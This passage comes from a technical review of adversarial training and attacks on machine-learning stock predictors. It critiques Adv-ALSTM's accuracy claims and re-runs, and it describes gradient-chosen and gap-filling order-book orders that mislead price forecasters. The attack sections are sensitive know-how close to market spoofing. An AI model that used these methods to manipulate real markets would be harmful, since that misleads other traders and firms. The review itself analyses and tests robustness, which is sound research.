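l(y, ŷ) = max(0, 1 − yŷ).

The product yŷ is the margin, which is positive when the forecast is correct. The loss falls to zero only when the margin reaches 1, so a correct forecast with a smaller margin still adds to the loss. For example, a score ŷ of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.9 if the stock rises and 1.1 if it falls.

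Feng and colleagues did not perturb the prices. Computing gradients back through every day of the LSTM takes time, and they worried that changes on different days would interact in uncontrolled ways. They perturbed the vector e instead, just before the output layer, and minimised

Σ l(y, ŷ) + β Σ l(y, ŷ_adv) + (λ/2)‖Θ‖².

Here ŷ_adv = w·(e + r) + b is the score after the perturbation r, β sets the importance of the perturbed examples, and the last term penalises large values in Θ, the full set of weights. The perturbation is the gradient step of length ε described earlier, r = ε g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient with respect to e.

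### What the perturbation does

Because the output layer is linear, the effect of r has an exact formula. For an example with a margin below 1, the loss is 1 − y(w·e + b), and its gradient with respect to e is −yw. The perturbation is therefore r = −εy w/‖w‖, and the new margin is

yŷ_adv = yŷ − ε‖w‖.

Every such example loses the same amount of margin, the perturbation size times the length of the output weights. Its ordinary and adversarial losses add up to

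(1 + β)(1 − yŷ) + βε‖w‖.

An example with a margin of 1 or more has no loss and receives no perturbation. This kind of adversarial training therefore gives the hinge loss slightly more weight relative to the general weight penalty, and adds a penalty on the output weights that is proportional to the number of examples with a margin below 1.

If a stock rises after a score of 0.10, with ‖w‖ = 2, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.5, the perturbation lowers the score to zero. The ordinary loss is then 0.90, the adversarial loss is 1.00 and the total is 0.90 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 1.40. The new penalty contributes only 0.05 of this total. *Adversarial Training Attentive LSTM*, an independent re-implementation, uses default values of ε = 0.001 and β = 0.05, with which the penalty in this example would add only 0.0001 to a loss of 0.945. If the best settings in the original experiments were close to these, it is hard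 to see how the perturbation itself could have improved accuracy by two points.

In the formula, every perturbation lies along the direction of w and only its sign depends on the example, which also weakens the idea that the perturbations imitate the randomness of prices. The penalty itself was probably close to a constant times ‖w‖ during training. Feng and colleagues call it adaptive because examples drop out once their margin is large enough, but nearly all of Adv-ALSTM's scores on the validation and test data lay between −0.6 and 0.6, so practically no example reached the required margin of 1. The training data probably looked similar, since Zu, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrained the model in *Adv-SHNets* and found that its training loss stopped falling at around 0.85 to 0.89.

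A score more than ε‖w‖ from zero cannot change sign when the hidden vector e is perturbed by at most ε. This does not establish resistance to an attacker, because an outsider cannot change e directly and the guarantee does not limit how far e moves when someone alters a price. Retraining a predictor on an attacker's changes to the price data is a different procedure.

### Accuracy on two datasets

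Feng and colleagues used two datasets that later became standard benchmarks. ACL18, from Xu and Cohen, covers 88 US stocks. Its training data end in July 2015, its validation data (used to choose settings) cover August and September, and its test data cover October to December 2015. KDD17 covers 50 US stocks, with training data from 2007 to 2014, validation data from 2015 and test data from 2016. The neural-network results below are averages over five training runs, except the StockNet figure on ACL18, which comes from Xu and Cohen's paper.

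| Method | ACL18 accuracy | ACL18 MCC | KDD17 accuracy | KDD17 MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum rule | 47.01% | −0.064 | 49.75% | −0.013 |
| Mean-reversion rule | 46.21% | −0.078 | 48.46% | −0.037 |
| LSTM | 53.18% | 0.067 | 51.62% | 0.018 |
| StockNet, prices only | 54.96% | 0.017 | 51.93% | 0.034 |
| Attentive LSTM | 54.90% | 0.104 | 51.94% | 0.026 |
| Attentive LSTM with random noise | 55.08% | 0.110 | 52.43% | 0.041 |
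| Adv-ALSTM | 57.20% | 0.148 | 53.05% | 0.052 |

Adversarial training added 2.30 points of accuracy on ACL18 and 1.11 on KDD17. Random noise added only 0.18 and 0.49, which Feng and colleagues take as evidence that the direction of the perturbation matters. However, the noise version's accuracy on ACL18 varied by about 2 points between runs, nearly as much as the gap between it and Adv-ALSTM. Feng and colleagues also describe adding the noise to the input, whereas the adversarial perturbation is added to e, so the two perturbations may differ in more than direction.

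The simple mean-reversion rule, which predicts that a price will return to its 30-day average, was right 46.21 per cent of the time on ACL18. The opposite prediction would therefore have been right about 53.8 per cent of the time, more often than the LSTM. Nobody could have known in advance to reverse the rule, but its score shows how much a pattern peculiar to one quarter can contribute to accuracy.

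Feng and colleagues also perturbed e in the trained models. The plain model's relative drop in accuracy was on average 4.31 times as large as Adv-ALSTM's, and its relative drop in MCC was 6.34 times as large. This is largely because scores near zero change sign most easily, and the plain model's scores lay between about −0.2 and 0.3, a range less than half as wide as Adv-ALSTM's. Feng and colleagues treat Adv-ALSTM's wider range as evidence that its examples lie further from the decision boundary. That distance also depends on ‖w‖, so the wider range proves this only if the output weights have not grown as well.

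### How much of the gain is real?

The 54.96 per cent listed for StockNet in the comparison is the accuracy of TechnicalAnalyst, Xu and Cohen's variant of StockNet that uses only prices. This variant is a reasonable rival for Adv-ALSTM, which also uses only prices, but Feng and colleagues label it simply "StockNet" in their table and describe it as the state of the art in their abstract. The full StockNet, which also uses tweets, was a percentage point more accurate than Adv-ALSTM on ACL18, though Adv-ALSTM had the higher MCC, 0.148 to 0.081.

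A bigger problem is that both datasets leave out days with small price moves, which traders can't identify in advance. Suppose that on ACL18 Adv-ALSTM is right 57.2 per cent of the time on the 61 per cent of cases that remain and guesses at random on the other 39 per cent. Its accuracy across all days would be 54.4 per cent. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022) defends the filter on the ground that small moves are hard to profit from after transaction costs. That is true, but a trader who follows the model pays those costs on the quiet days too. *Predicting Stock Movement with BERTweet and Transformers* (2025) still uses the same dataset and thresholds.

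Future prices can leak into a test in other ways. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) criticises studies that smooth the price series before both training and testing. The model is then tested against a smoothed curve instead of real prices, which can reduce its reported error on the S&P 500 by 10 to 20 index points without improving its forecasts.

Chance also matters. Xu and Cohen's test set contains 3,720 movements. If these were independent, the standard error of an accuracy near 55 per cent would be

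√(0.55 × 0.45 / 3,720) = 0.008,

or 0.8 points. Two models tested on the same examples share many errors, which makes their difference more certain than two separate tests would. If they disagree on 30 per cent of the examples, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.3 / 3,720), or 0.9 points, and the gain of 2.3 points is about two and a half standard errors.

But the examples aren't independent. The test quarter had 64 trading days, which makes about 58 examples per day, and most stocks fall when the market falls. If the difference between the two models' results has a correlation of 0.1 between stocks on the same day, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 57 × 0.1 = 6.7, and the standard error rises from 0.9 to 2.3 points, the same size as the gain. The true correlation could be lower or higher, but 64 days of one market are too few to establish whether a difference this small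 is real. KDD17 has a full year of test data, which helps, but the gain there was only half as large.

### Re-runs by other researchers

The best check on Adv-ALSTM comes from Yoo, Soun and colleagues (2021), who used it as a baseline for their own model in *Accurate Multivariate Stock Movement Prediction via Data-Axis Transformer with Multi-Level Contexts*. They took the processed data and date splits from Feng and colleagues' public code, ran each model with ten random seeds, and added four more markets.

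| Test data | Attentive LSTM | Adv-ALSTM | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL18 (US) | 49.19% | 53.80% | +4.61 |
| KDD17 (US) | 51.66% | 51.69% | +0.03 |
| NDX100 (US) | 52.60% | 54.04% | +1.44 |
| CSI300 (China) | 53.15% | 53.37% | +0.22 |
| NI225 (Japan) | 50.60% | 51.60% | +1.00 |
| FTSE100 (UK) | 51.06% | 50.66% | −0.40 |

In tests by Yoo and colleagues, Adv-ALSTM's accuracy on ACL18 was 3.4 percentage points lower than in the original paper, and on KDD17 it no longer outperformed the plain model. Adversarial training still improved accuracy on ACL18 by far more than the variation between seeds, but the plain model was right less than half the time. On the NDX100 stocks, Adv-ALSTM's MCC was 0.005, so its 54 per cent accuracy came almost entirely from forecasting the more common direction. Yoo and colleagues ran the rival models with the default settings of their public code,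 and tuning them for each market might have raised these scores. Their own model, which learns how stocks influence one another and uses no adversarial training, reached 57.44 per cent accuracy on ACL18.

Other comparisons are mixed. *DGDNN* (2024) lists Adv-ALSTM at between 51.2 and 53.4 per cent on three further test sets, well below Yoo and colleagues' model at 58.3 to 59.3 per cent. More favourable evidence comes from STLAT, a 2022 predictor by Li, Dai and Zheng that combines adversarial training with transfer learning, the reuse of what a model has learned from other data. *Spatiotemporal Transformer for Stock Movement Prediction* (2023) gives STLAT's accuracy as 64.56 per cent on ACL18 and 58.27 per cent on KDD17. Its comparisons imply that removing adversarial training made STLAT 2 to 3 points less accurate on ACL18 and 4 to 6 points less accurate on KDD17, depending on whether the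 quoted percentages are relative or in percentage points. Adversarial training may therefore work better in some models than in others, but the STLAT results come from the same two filtered datasets.

### Adv-SHNets

Zu and colleagues thought a single day's prices contain too little information for an LSTM to learn from. Their predictor, Adv-SHNets, divides the price history into overlapping segments, runs an LSTM on each, weights the segments by attention, and passes the results to a second LSTM. The last hidden vector e goes through an output layer, as in Adv-ALSTM.

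Zu and colleagues use a different adversarial step. As printed, it chooses the perturbation that most increases the absolute value of the score, up to a cap of 0.6, without using the true label. This makes the model more confident in whatever it already forecasts. A correct forecast with a score of 0.1 would move further above zero and its loss would fall, so the perturbed example would be easier than the original. Only wrong forecasts would become harder, so the step doesn't train the model against the worst case, whether or not it improves accuracy.

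Zu and colleagues report an accuracy of 65.87 per cent on ACL18, with an MCC of 0.190, and 61.14 per cent on KDD17, with an MCC of 0.193. They list Adv-ALSTM at 53.04 and 50.94 per cent. However, a plain LSTM in the same table reaches 65.50 per cent on ACL18 with an MCC of 0.002. An MCC that low means the model can barely tell rises from falls, so it can reach that accuracy only if about two thirds of the labels are the same and it nearly always predicts the common one. Xu and Cohen chose their thresholds to make the two classes equal in size across the dataset, so the labels in this comparison probably follow another rule, and the accuracies cannot be compared with the 57.20 per cent of the original Adv-ALSTM.

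The MCC is a better guide here, and Adv-SHNets has the highest MCC on both datasets. But some of the paper's reported results conflict. Zu and colleagues claim the best result on every measure, whereas in their table another model has higher accuracy on KDD17, at 61.70 per cent. They give the improvement in accuracy over Adv-ALSTM on ACL18 as 12.07 per cent, but the figures in the table imply 24 per cent. When they varied the number and overlap of the segments on ACL18, accuracy peaked at about 58 per cent, nearly eight percentage points below their main result.

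Zu and colleagues removed one component at a time and found that accuracy was lower without adversarial training in most cases. They conclude that the training made the model robust to noise in stock data, but they did not test it against an attacker or measure trading returns.

### From accuracy to returns

*A Survey of Large Language Models in Finance (FinLLMs)* (2024) says accuracy is not enough to judge stock predictors and calls for backtests and the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a risk-free investment divided by the standard deviation of returns. Feng and colleagues reported neither. Yoo and colleagues ran a simple backtest that each day bought the three stocks with the highest forecast probability of a rise. Adv-ALSTM's portfolio had sudden drops on ACL18 and two other datasets, and on the Chinese stocks it lost money while the market index rose slightly. Yoo and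 colleagues mention no trading costs, which would have made the results worse. None of the re-runs shows a profit for Adv-ALSTM after costs.

Cheng, Huang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Perturbations Help Reduce Investment Risks?*, aimed to improve returns directly, rather than the accuracy of predicted price directions. In their example, one model correctly predicted the direction of four stocks out of five on a given day, and another only three. The less accurate model earned more than ten times as much because its top choice was the stock that rose most. Their models therefore rank all stocks by expected return, buy the top five each day and sell them the next.

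Their method, split variational adversarial training, deliberately makes the model robust for some stocks and sensitive for others. The adversarial loss is

L_adv = Σ r_i × L_i,

where r_i is the return that stock i went on to earn and L_i is the model's loss on a perturbed version of that stock's data. A stock that gained 2 per cent has a weight of 0.02, so training reduces its loss and keeps its score accurate under perturbation. A stock that lost 3 per cent has a weight of −0.03, so training pushes its loss under perturbation up. Cheng and colleagues hoped that the model would learn to recognise risky stocks by their unstable scores and rank them lower.

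The "variational" part is a second network that generates the perturbations. It takes the usual gradient perturbation and the stock's data, compresses them into a small set of random variables, and produces a new perturbation of length ε. After training, it can do this without the stock's future return, which is needed to compute a gradient perturbation. An investor can therefore perturb today's data 50 times and see how much a stock's rank changes. In a sample of 50 stocks from each market, most of those with stable ranks gained and most with unstable ranks lost. Such a clear separation would be remarkable for daily returns, and 50 stocks are too few to establish it.

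Cheng and colleagues added the method to an existing ranking model, STHAN-SR. The US tests cover 237 trading days in 2017, and the Chinese test covers 456 days from April 2020 to March 2022. "Conventional" below means adversarial training with the same generator but equal weights for all stocks.

| Market | Strategy | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Worst daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | Hold the index | 24% | 2.43 | 2.57% |
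| Nasdaq | Original model | 44% | 1.42 | 6.37% |
| Nasdaq | Conventional | 47% | 2.84 | 3.68% |
| Nasdaq | Split | 59% | 3.10 | 3.29% |
| New York | Hold the index | 14% | 1.96 | 1.58% |
| New York | Original model | 33% | 1.12 | 6.09% |
| New York | Conventional | 12% | 1.26 | 1.77% |
| New York | Split | 38% | 2.61 | 3.13% |
| China | Hold the index | 22% | 0.71 | 4.50% |
| China | Original model | 71% | 1.09 | 7.80% |
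| China | Conventional | 69% | 1.26 | 6.69% |
| China | Split | 79% | 1.50 | 5.88% |

The split method had the highest return and Sharpe ratio in all three markets, and its worst daily loss was about half the original model's in the two US markets. On Nasdaq, conventional adversarial training accounted for most of the improvement in the Sharpe ratio. In New York, it reduced the return from 33 to 12 per cent, below that of the index, so the improvement there came from the split. Cheng and colleagues also added the method to five other models and tested each on six datasets, three of them from the 2008 financial crisis. The method improved 85 of the 90 results.

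These returns leave out trading costs, which matter a great deal because the strategy may replace its whole portfolio every day. On Nasdaq, the split method returns 0.25 per cent a day, 0.15 percentage points more than the index, so an investor does better by holding the index if daily trading costs exceed that difference. The corresponding limits are 0.10 per cent in New York and 0.125 per cent in China. Some stocks stay in the top five from day to day, which reduces the cost, but many of the 1,026 Nasdaq stocks in the test are small companies whose spreads alone could exceed these limits. Cheng and colleagues say they remain cautious about whether daily returns are predictable at all in the internet era.

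They did not test the method against an attacker either, and it may make the model less secure. It trains the model to give unstable scores to stocks that are about to fall. An attacker who wants the model to buy such a stock might then need to change the stock's data less than before.

Adversarial training has a better record after trading costs in hedging, where a bank that has sold an option trades the underlying share to offset its risk. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) charged 0.5 per cent of the value of each trade in a simulated market and found clear advantages over ordinary training when data were scarce. *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026) fitted its simulations to the share prices of five large US companies in different periods and also found benefits, though their size varied by stock. These results do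 not apply to predicting tomorrow's price, because a hedger needs to limit losses over many possible price paths and does not have to forecast which one will occur.

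## 2020 to 2026: Orders placed to mislead order-book predictors

The simulated spoofers described earlier placed their misleading orders by a fixed rule. Goldblum and colleagues instead used gradients to find the orders that would most mislead a particular model.

### A price that moves without a trade

Their models do not take in the whole order book. Each snapshot gives them a single number, the size-weighted average of the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices:

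A = (p₁s₁ + … + p₂₀s₂₀) / (s₁ + … + s₂₀),

where sᵢ is the number of shares waiting at price pᵢ. Suppose the book contains only 1,000 shares to buy at $9.00 and 1,000 for sale at $9.01. The average is $9.005. If somebody offers another 1,000 shares at $9.01, it becomes (1,000 × 9.00 + 2,000 × 9.01) / 3,000, or about $9.0067. Nobody has traded, and the mid-price is still $9.005.

The direction of the change is odd. More shares for sale would normally suggest a fall, and the queue imbalance in this book drops from 0 to −0.33. The size-weighted average rises because the new shares have a price above it. In general, an order for s shares at price p changes the average by

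s(p − A) / (S + s),

where S is the number of shares already in the book. The effect grows with the order's distance from the average. In the small book above, 1,000 shares offered at $9.10 would move the average 19 times as far as 1,000 offered at $9.01, and they would be much less likely to sell.

This makes the size-weighted average an unusually easy input to manipulate. The attack that Goldblum and colleagues illustrate placed most of its orders at the edges of the book, as expected from the formula. In Fabre and Challet's model of bitcoin and ether, by contrast, orders close to the market price had the most influence. Goldblum and colleagues' results may therefore overstate the danger to predictors that give more weight to those orders.

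### Three stocks and three kinds of model

Goldblum and colleagues used a month of Nasdaq data from September and October 2019 for each of three stocks, Ford, General Electric and Nvidia, taking only the first hour of trading each day. They used 16 days for training and four for testing. A snapshot every hundredth of a second gives 6,000 averages per minute. A model uses one minute of these averages to forecast whether the price will rise, fall or barely change over the next ten seconds. They set the thresholds so that "barely change" covers a third of the training cases.

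For each stock, they trained a linear classifier, a multilayer perceptron (a fully connected network, here with four hidden layers of 8,000 units each) and an LSTM. Accuracy ranged from 34.15 to 37.11 per cent, compared with 33.33 per cent for random guessing.

Goldblum and colleagues estimate a standard error of 0.5 points by treating their 10,000 test examples as independent. But the four test hours contain only about 1,400 separate ten-second periods, so 1.3 points or higher is more realistic. The best model's edge of 3.8 points is then about three standard errors, and the weakest model's edge of 0.8 points is indistinguishable from luck.

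### Searching for the worst orders

The attacker may add a whole number of shares at any of the 20 prices in any of the 6,000 snapshots, which makes 120,000 quantities to choose. A small market simulation carries each order forward through the later snapshots:

1. The attacker places an order at a fixed dollar price.
2. The simulation adds its shares to every later snapshot that includes that price.
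3. When a trade occurs at that price in the historical data, the simulation treats the whole order as filled and removes it.

If the attacker offers 50 shares at the third-best selling price and the best price then disappears, those 50 shares are now at the second-best price. The simulation has to track such shifts while remaining differentiable, so that the attacker can calculate how each order affects the model's loss.

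With a for the orders and δ(a) for the shares they add to each snapshot, the search is

maximise L(f(A(x + δ(a))), y) subject to C(a) ≤ $100,000.

Here x is the original book, f is the predictor, y is the correct label and C(a) is the capital required, which is the total value of the attacker's orders. The search takes up to 200 gradient steps of random size. It stops when the forecast becomes wrong or when the orders, rounded to whole shares, exceed the capital limit. The rounding adds 0.95 to each quantity and drops the fraction, so even a twentieth of a share becomes a full share.

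| Stock | Model | Accuracy without attack | Change with random orders | Change with chosen orders | Average capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.66% | −0.27 | −18.00 | $26,808 |
| Ford | Perceptron | 36.56% | −3.44 | −29.34 | $24,055 |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.40% | −0.86 | −14.64 | $10,340 |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.41% | −1.38 | −16.88 | $34,513 |
| General Electric | Perceptron | 36.87% | −3.22 | −27.00 | $23,853 |
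| General Electric | LSTM | 35.65% | −2.64 | −15.06 | $12,580 |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.15% | +3.32 | −5.17 | $53,805 |
| Nvidia | Perceptron | 35.69% | −1.30 | −8.09 | $49,556 |
| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.11% | −1.23 | −1.55 | $5,327 |

The changes are in percentage points. On Ford, about $24,000 of well-chosen orders, 0.4 per cent of the shares in the book, turned four out of five of the perceptron's correct forecasts wrong. Random orders worth more than $2 million lowered its accuracy by only 3.44 points. Under attack, the perceptron was right 7 per cent of the time, far less often than random guessing, which is possible only because the attacker knows the right answer and steers the model away from it.

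The attacker needs the capital to place the orders but loses little of it. Few orders filled within the minute, and the price was about as likely to rise as to fall afterwards, so the average loss was under $1 before fees.

The attack largely failed on Nvidia. Its shares cost about $180 at the time, while Ford's cost $9, and its trading volume was about a fifth of Ford's. A $100,000 limit buys roughly 11,000 Ford shares but only 550 Nvidia shares. Rounding orders to whole shares also matters more in a thin book, where it loses the small adjustments computed from the gradient.

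### One set of orders for every minute

Nobody could carry out this attack in a live market, because the attacker would need the predictor's weights, a full minute of data in advance, and knowledge of whether the price will rise or fall after that minute. Goldblum and colleagues recommend the method as a stress test because it exposes weaknesses that a backtest would miss.

Their universal attack removes the need to know the future. The attacker picks a target forecast, such as "down", and looks for one sequence of orders that produces it in as many past minutes as possible:

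minimise over a the sum over past minutes of { L(f(A(x + δ(a))), target) + γ T(δ(a)) }.

The penalty T grows with the size of the orders relative to the book, and γ sets its weight. The sequence gives each order's distance from the best price in price levels, so it can be used at any stock price. To compute it, Goldblum and colleagues took 200 batches of 50 training minutes, made five gradient steps on each minute and added 1.5 times the average result to the sequence. They set negative quantities to zero, because an attacker cannot remove other people's orders.

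They then applied the finished sequence to unseen minutes of Ford trading. They counted a success when a forecast that had been correct, and different from the target, changed to the target. The table shows the success rates for orders that made up about 1 per cent of the book:

| Model under attack | Orders computed on the linear model | Orders computed on the perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.50% | 11.90% |
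| Perceptron | 23.75% | 36.10% |
| LSTM | 31.21% | 40.46% |

The highest figure is for a true transfer attack, in which orders computed on the perceptron were used against the LSTM, but it covers only forecasts that were correct before the attack. The LSTM was right 36.4 per cent of the time, and about two thirds of those forecasts would lie outside the target class, so the attack made a correct forecast wrong in roughly a tenth of all minutes. Goldblum and colleagues give no success rate for random orders of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the design of the sequence.

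The LSTM had seemed fairly robust when the researchers attacked it directly. They suspect gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are a poor guide to its weaknesses, so a gradient search misses damaging inputs. The transfer results support this explanation. A trading firm that tested its LSTM only with the model's own gradients would overestimate how robust it is.

The penalty on size reduced the volume of orders the attack needed. In one comparison, a sequence of orders computed without the penalty made up 3.8 per cent of the book and fooled a model in 157 of 341 minutes. With the penalty, the sequence made up 0.9 per cent and fooled the model in 123 minutes.

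An attacker who wants the model to forecast a fall places sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. Goldblum and colleagues describe this in one place as imitating downward momentum and in another as creating a local low or high from which the model predicts the price will return. The second explanation fits the arithmetic better, because the final sell orders push the size-weighted average up, and a model that predicts a return to the previous level will forecast a fall.

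The attacker still has to guess a good deal about the target. The substitute model and the target both used size-weighted averages of the same stock over the same minute and forecast the same ten seconds. A firm that reads the full book or combines it with other data might be much harder to fool. Goldblum and colleagues also do not simulate the target's trades, so they give no figures for the victim's losses or the attacker's gains.

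### What a replay leaves out

The simulation uses historical data, so it doesn't show how other traders would react to the attacker's orders. In a real market, they might copy those orders, trade against them or cancel their own, any of which would change the input the attacker had planned. The simulation also fills and removes a new order after one small trade, though such a trade would not normally reach the back of the queue. This overstates the risk of unwanted trades and shortens the time the order can influence the model.

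Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, consider the method suitable only for stocks with little trading, because the book may have changed completely by the time the attacker's orders arrive. The Nvidia result suggests the opposite, since the attack was weakest on a stock with comparatively low volume. Neither group tested the attack with a realistic delay. Both could be right, since the attack may fail on busy stocks because their books change too fast and on thinly traded, expensive stocks because their books are too coarse.

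Apple's order book would change roughly 20 times during a 200-step gradient search. *Event History Over Scale* (Schaurecker, Strand and colleagues, 2026) measured a very small order-book predictor at 0.48 milliseconds per forecast on a laptop processor. Even if a gradient step took no longer than a forecast, 200 steps would take about a tenth of a second. In the paper's data, Apple's order book changed every 4.5 milliseconds on average.

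A universal sequence of orders needs no search at the moment of attack, but its timing is also a problem. Goldblum and colleagues started the sequence at the beginning of the model's one-minute input window and did not test other starting points. A live predictor would probably forecast many times a minute from a moving window, so the sequence would align with the window only briefly.

In *Adversarial trading*, Miot (2021) placed attack orders in a simulated market where they could trade and influence others. The market has one market maker and 40 investors, about half of whom only buy and about half of whom only sell. The market maker raises both quotes by 10 per cent if the book holds more shares to buy than to sell, and lowers them by 10 per cent if it holds more to sell than to buy. The attacker, which does not know this rule, trains a logistic regression on the public order book to predict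 the next price move. It then calculates which quantities to change to mislead that model, and places orders of one lot at up to 20 levels on each side. The levels nearest the market hold 16 to 19 lots on average.

Over 5,000 simulations of 200 rounds, the market maker's median profit was 92 per cent of its level without the attacker. When Miot replaced the attacker with a trader who placed the same kind of orders in random directions, it was 95 per cent. Mean profit fell to 67 per cent with the attacker and 71 per cent with the random trader. Most of the damage therefore came from having another trader place small orders throughout the book, and the careful design of the attacker's orders added little. The attacker lost about 50,000 units of money on average, while the investors' average loss fell from 4,000 to 2,000.

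The small effect of Miot's attack contrasts sharply with the replay on historical Ford data, where chosen orders did more than eight times as much damage to the perceptron as random ones. Miot's attacker does not know the next price move, computes its orders on a substitute and bears the cost when they fill. However, the market maker follows a simple rule and is not a trained predictor, so the result is weak evidence of how a neural network would fare in the same market.

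*Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) examines LOBGAN, a neural network that generates order flow for a more realistic simulated market. Simple strategies that began and ended with no shares made unrealistically large profits in this market. An attack that succeeds in such a simulator may therefore be exploiting the simulator's mistakes.

### One-share orders in the gaps

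Some predictors fail under much cruder attacks. *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2021) examines the usual input format, which has forty numbers per snapshot and skips prices at which nobody has placed an order. If a book has shares for sale at 10.02 and 10.04, those prices are levels one and two. A single share offered at 10.03 becomes level two and moves every level behind it back by one.

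In the paper's illustration, four one-share orders at prices near 10.00, worth about $40 in all, fill the gaps in a book with five levels on each side. The mid-price stays the same, but the range of prices the model receives shrinks from 9.91–10.08 to 9.94–10.06, and the absolute changes in the 20 input numbers add up to nearly 400.

Wu and colleagues tested this on FI-2010, a public benchmark with ten days of order-book data for five Finnish stocks. They trained the models on ordinary data, then filled gaps behind the best prices in the test data with minimum-size orders. This requires no gradients, knowledge of the model or information about the future. They compared the standard input with two alternatives. One lists the number of shares at each of 41 consecutive prices around the mid-price, including zeros for empty prices. The other, called market depth, gives the running total of these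 numbers outwards from the mid-price.

| Model | Input | Accuracy without attack | Gaps filled on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLOB | Standard levels | 77.30% | 51.35% |
| LSTM | Standard levels | 70.74% | 57.79% |
| LSTM | Shares at each price | 75.15% | 75.15% |
| LSTM | Market depth | 77.46% | 77.47% |
| Temporal convolutional network | Market depth | 78.81% | 78.80% |

Among the models with standard input, DeepLOB, a widely used network with convolutional layers and an LSTM, had the highest accuracy before the attack and lost the most under it. The paper's text gives its accuracy under attack as 47.5 per cent, which conflicts with the table. Convolutional layers apply the same weights to neighbouring levels, which makes sense only if the levels are evenly spaced. Changing the input format removed the attack's effect and also raised accuracy on ordinary data.

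The new input formats defend against very little, though. In them, filling a gap only changes a zero to a one or adds one share to a running total, and only an extremely fragile model would react to that. Wu and colleagues did not test the new inputs against larger orders or a gradient search, and Goldblum and colleagues' attack succeeds by changing quantities alone.

The two attacks suit different stocks. Ford traded at $9 with a minimum price step of one cent, so its order book probably had few empty prices near the market price. A $180 stock such as Nvidia has many more possible prices close to the market, so some are more likely to be empty. A stock on which one attack fails may be vulnerable to the other, but no study has tried both on the same stock.

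Newer models don't use price levels. Schaurecker and colleagues' smallest predictor reads the latest 128 messages to the exchange (new orders, cancellations and trades). Extra orders can't shift its columns, but they take up places in the window. For Apple stock, 128 messages span about 0.6 seconds, and an attacker with a fast connection could fill much of that window with tiny orders and cancellations. The researchers did not test their models against an attacker.

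An attacker may not have to place orders in the target stock's own book. Fabre and Challet trained a second network on bitcoin and ether together and found that hypothetical orders in the bitcoin book changed its forecast for ether. The effect in the other direction was much less consistent. They averaged only ten observations for each combination of order size and distance, so the result is only weak evidence that predictors which read several markets have more points of attack, and it does not measure how serious the danger is.

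### Order-book predictors without an attacker

The attacks above would matter most against predictors that work well in today's markets. *DeepLOB* (2018) reported good accuracy on several London stocks over a three-month test period. But when Prata and colleagues retrained DeepLOB on six Nasdaq stocks from 2021, and again on the same stocks in 2022, its F1 score was 59.5 per cent both times. On the Finnish benchmark, they measured 71.4 per cent, compared with the 78.9 per cent originally reported. The newer markets were harder to predict even when the model was retrained on recent data.

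Some published scores were also hard to reproduce. The TransLOB model had a reported F1 score of 87.3 per cent on the Finnish data, but Prata and colleagues obtained 59.4. About half of their training runs during the search for good settings failed to beat random guessing. They found that the models' forecasts on the newer data agreed closely with one another. If different models rely on the same patterns, an attack computed on one is more likely to work on another, although Prata and colleagues did not test this.

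Researchers still claim records on the Finnish data from 2010. In *The Inference-Compute Frontier for Limit Order Book Prediction*, Hedges (2026) reports a macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for the three classes) of 0.82 when forecasting 10 market events ahead and 0.93 at 100 events. Strangely, the more distant future is easier to predict. Prata and colleagues saw the same pattern on this benchmark and suspect that it comes from the labels, which are noisy over short periods.

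Schaurecker and colleagues found the reverse on US data from 2024. They tested on days after the training period, and the table gives the best macro-F1 score of their two models:

| Stock | 100 events ahead | 200 events | 500 events | 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.667 | 0.537 | 0.445 | 0.400 |
| Bank of America | 0.735 | 0.589 | 0.455 | 0.393 |

A thousand events in Apple stock take about 4.5 seconds. At that horizon, a score of 0.400 is not far above the roughly 0.33 expected from random guessing, a small advantage similar to the one Goldblum and colleagues found at ten seconds. The Apple test covers one day, and the Bank of America test covers 14.

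Even the higher scores should be read with caution. The label compares the average mid-price over the last ten sampled steps with the average over a later ten. Suppose the mid-price was 100.00 for five steps, rose to 100.01 for the next five and then stayed there. The past average is 100.005 and the future average is 100.01, so the label can be "up" even though the price does not move after the forecast. Part of the answer is already in the past data. This matters most at the shortest horizon and probably explains some of the decline in the table. The threshold for a rise or fall is also calculated from price changes over the whole test period, which a live system could not know. Schaurecker and colleagues warn that the scores are therefore not achievable online.

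They adapted these labels from *TLOB* (Berti and Kasneci, 2025), which introduced a transformer, a network built on attention, for order-book data. TLOB improved on earlier models by an average of 3.7 F1 points on the Finnish benchmark, 1.3 on Tesla, 7.7 on Intel and 1.1 on bitcoin. Berti and Kasneci also found that F1 scores for stocks had fallen by 6.68 points over time. They attribute this to competition among traders, who trade on a pattern until it disappears.

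In their most useful test for a trader, Berti and Kasneci changed how far the price must move to count as "up" or "down". Most studies choose this threshold to make the three classes (up, down and stable) similar in size. Berti and Kasneci set it to the average spread, because a trader who buys at the best ask and later sells at the best bid loses the spread if the mid-price does not move. The model performed worse with this threshold, which counts only moves large enough to cover the main cost of trading.

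The spread can be hard to cover on a stock like Ford. At $9 a share, a one-cent spread is 0.11 per cent of the price, and the mid-price has to move by a full cent within the forecast period just to cover it. A trader using a three-class predictor that is right 36 per cent of the time would very probably lose money if they paid the spread on every trade. A market maker, who earns the spread, could still profit from such a forecast, but Goldblum and colleagues did not test that case.

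Prata and colleagues simulated trading on three days in July 2021, without charging any costs. A trader with $10,000 bought one share at each "up" signal and sold at a "down" signal. The strategy made money on only two of the six stocks, Netflix and the haulage company Landstar, the two that rose the most. Most models lost money on the two that fell the most. Because the trader could only bet on rises, the results mainly reflect the direction of the market and give little evidence of forecasting skill.

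### Adversarial training remains untried

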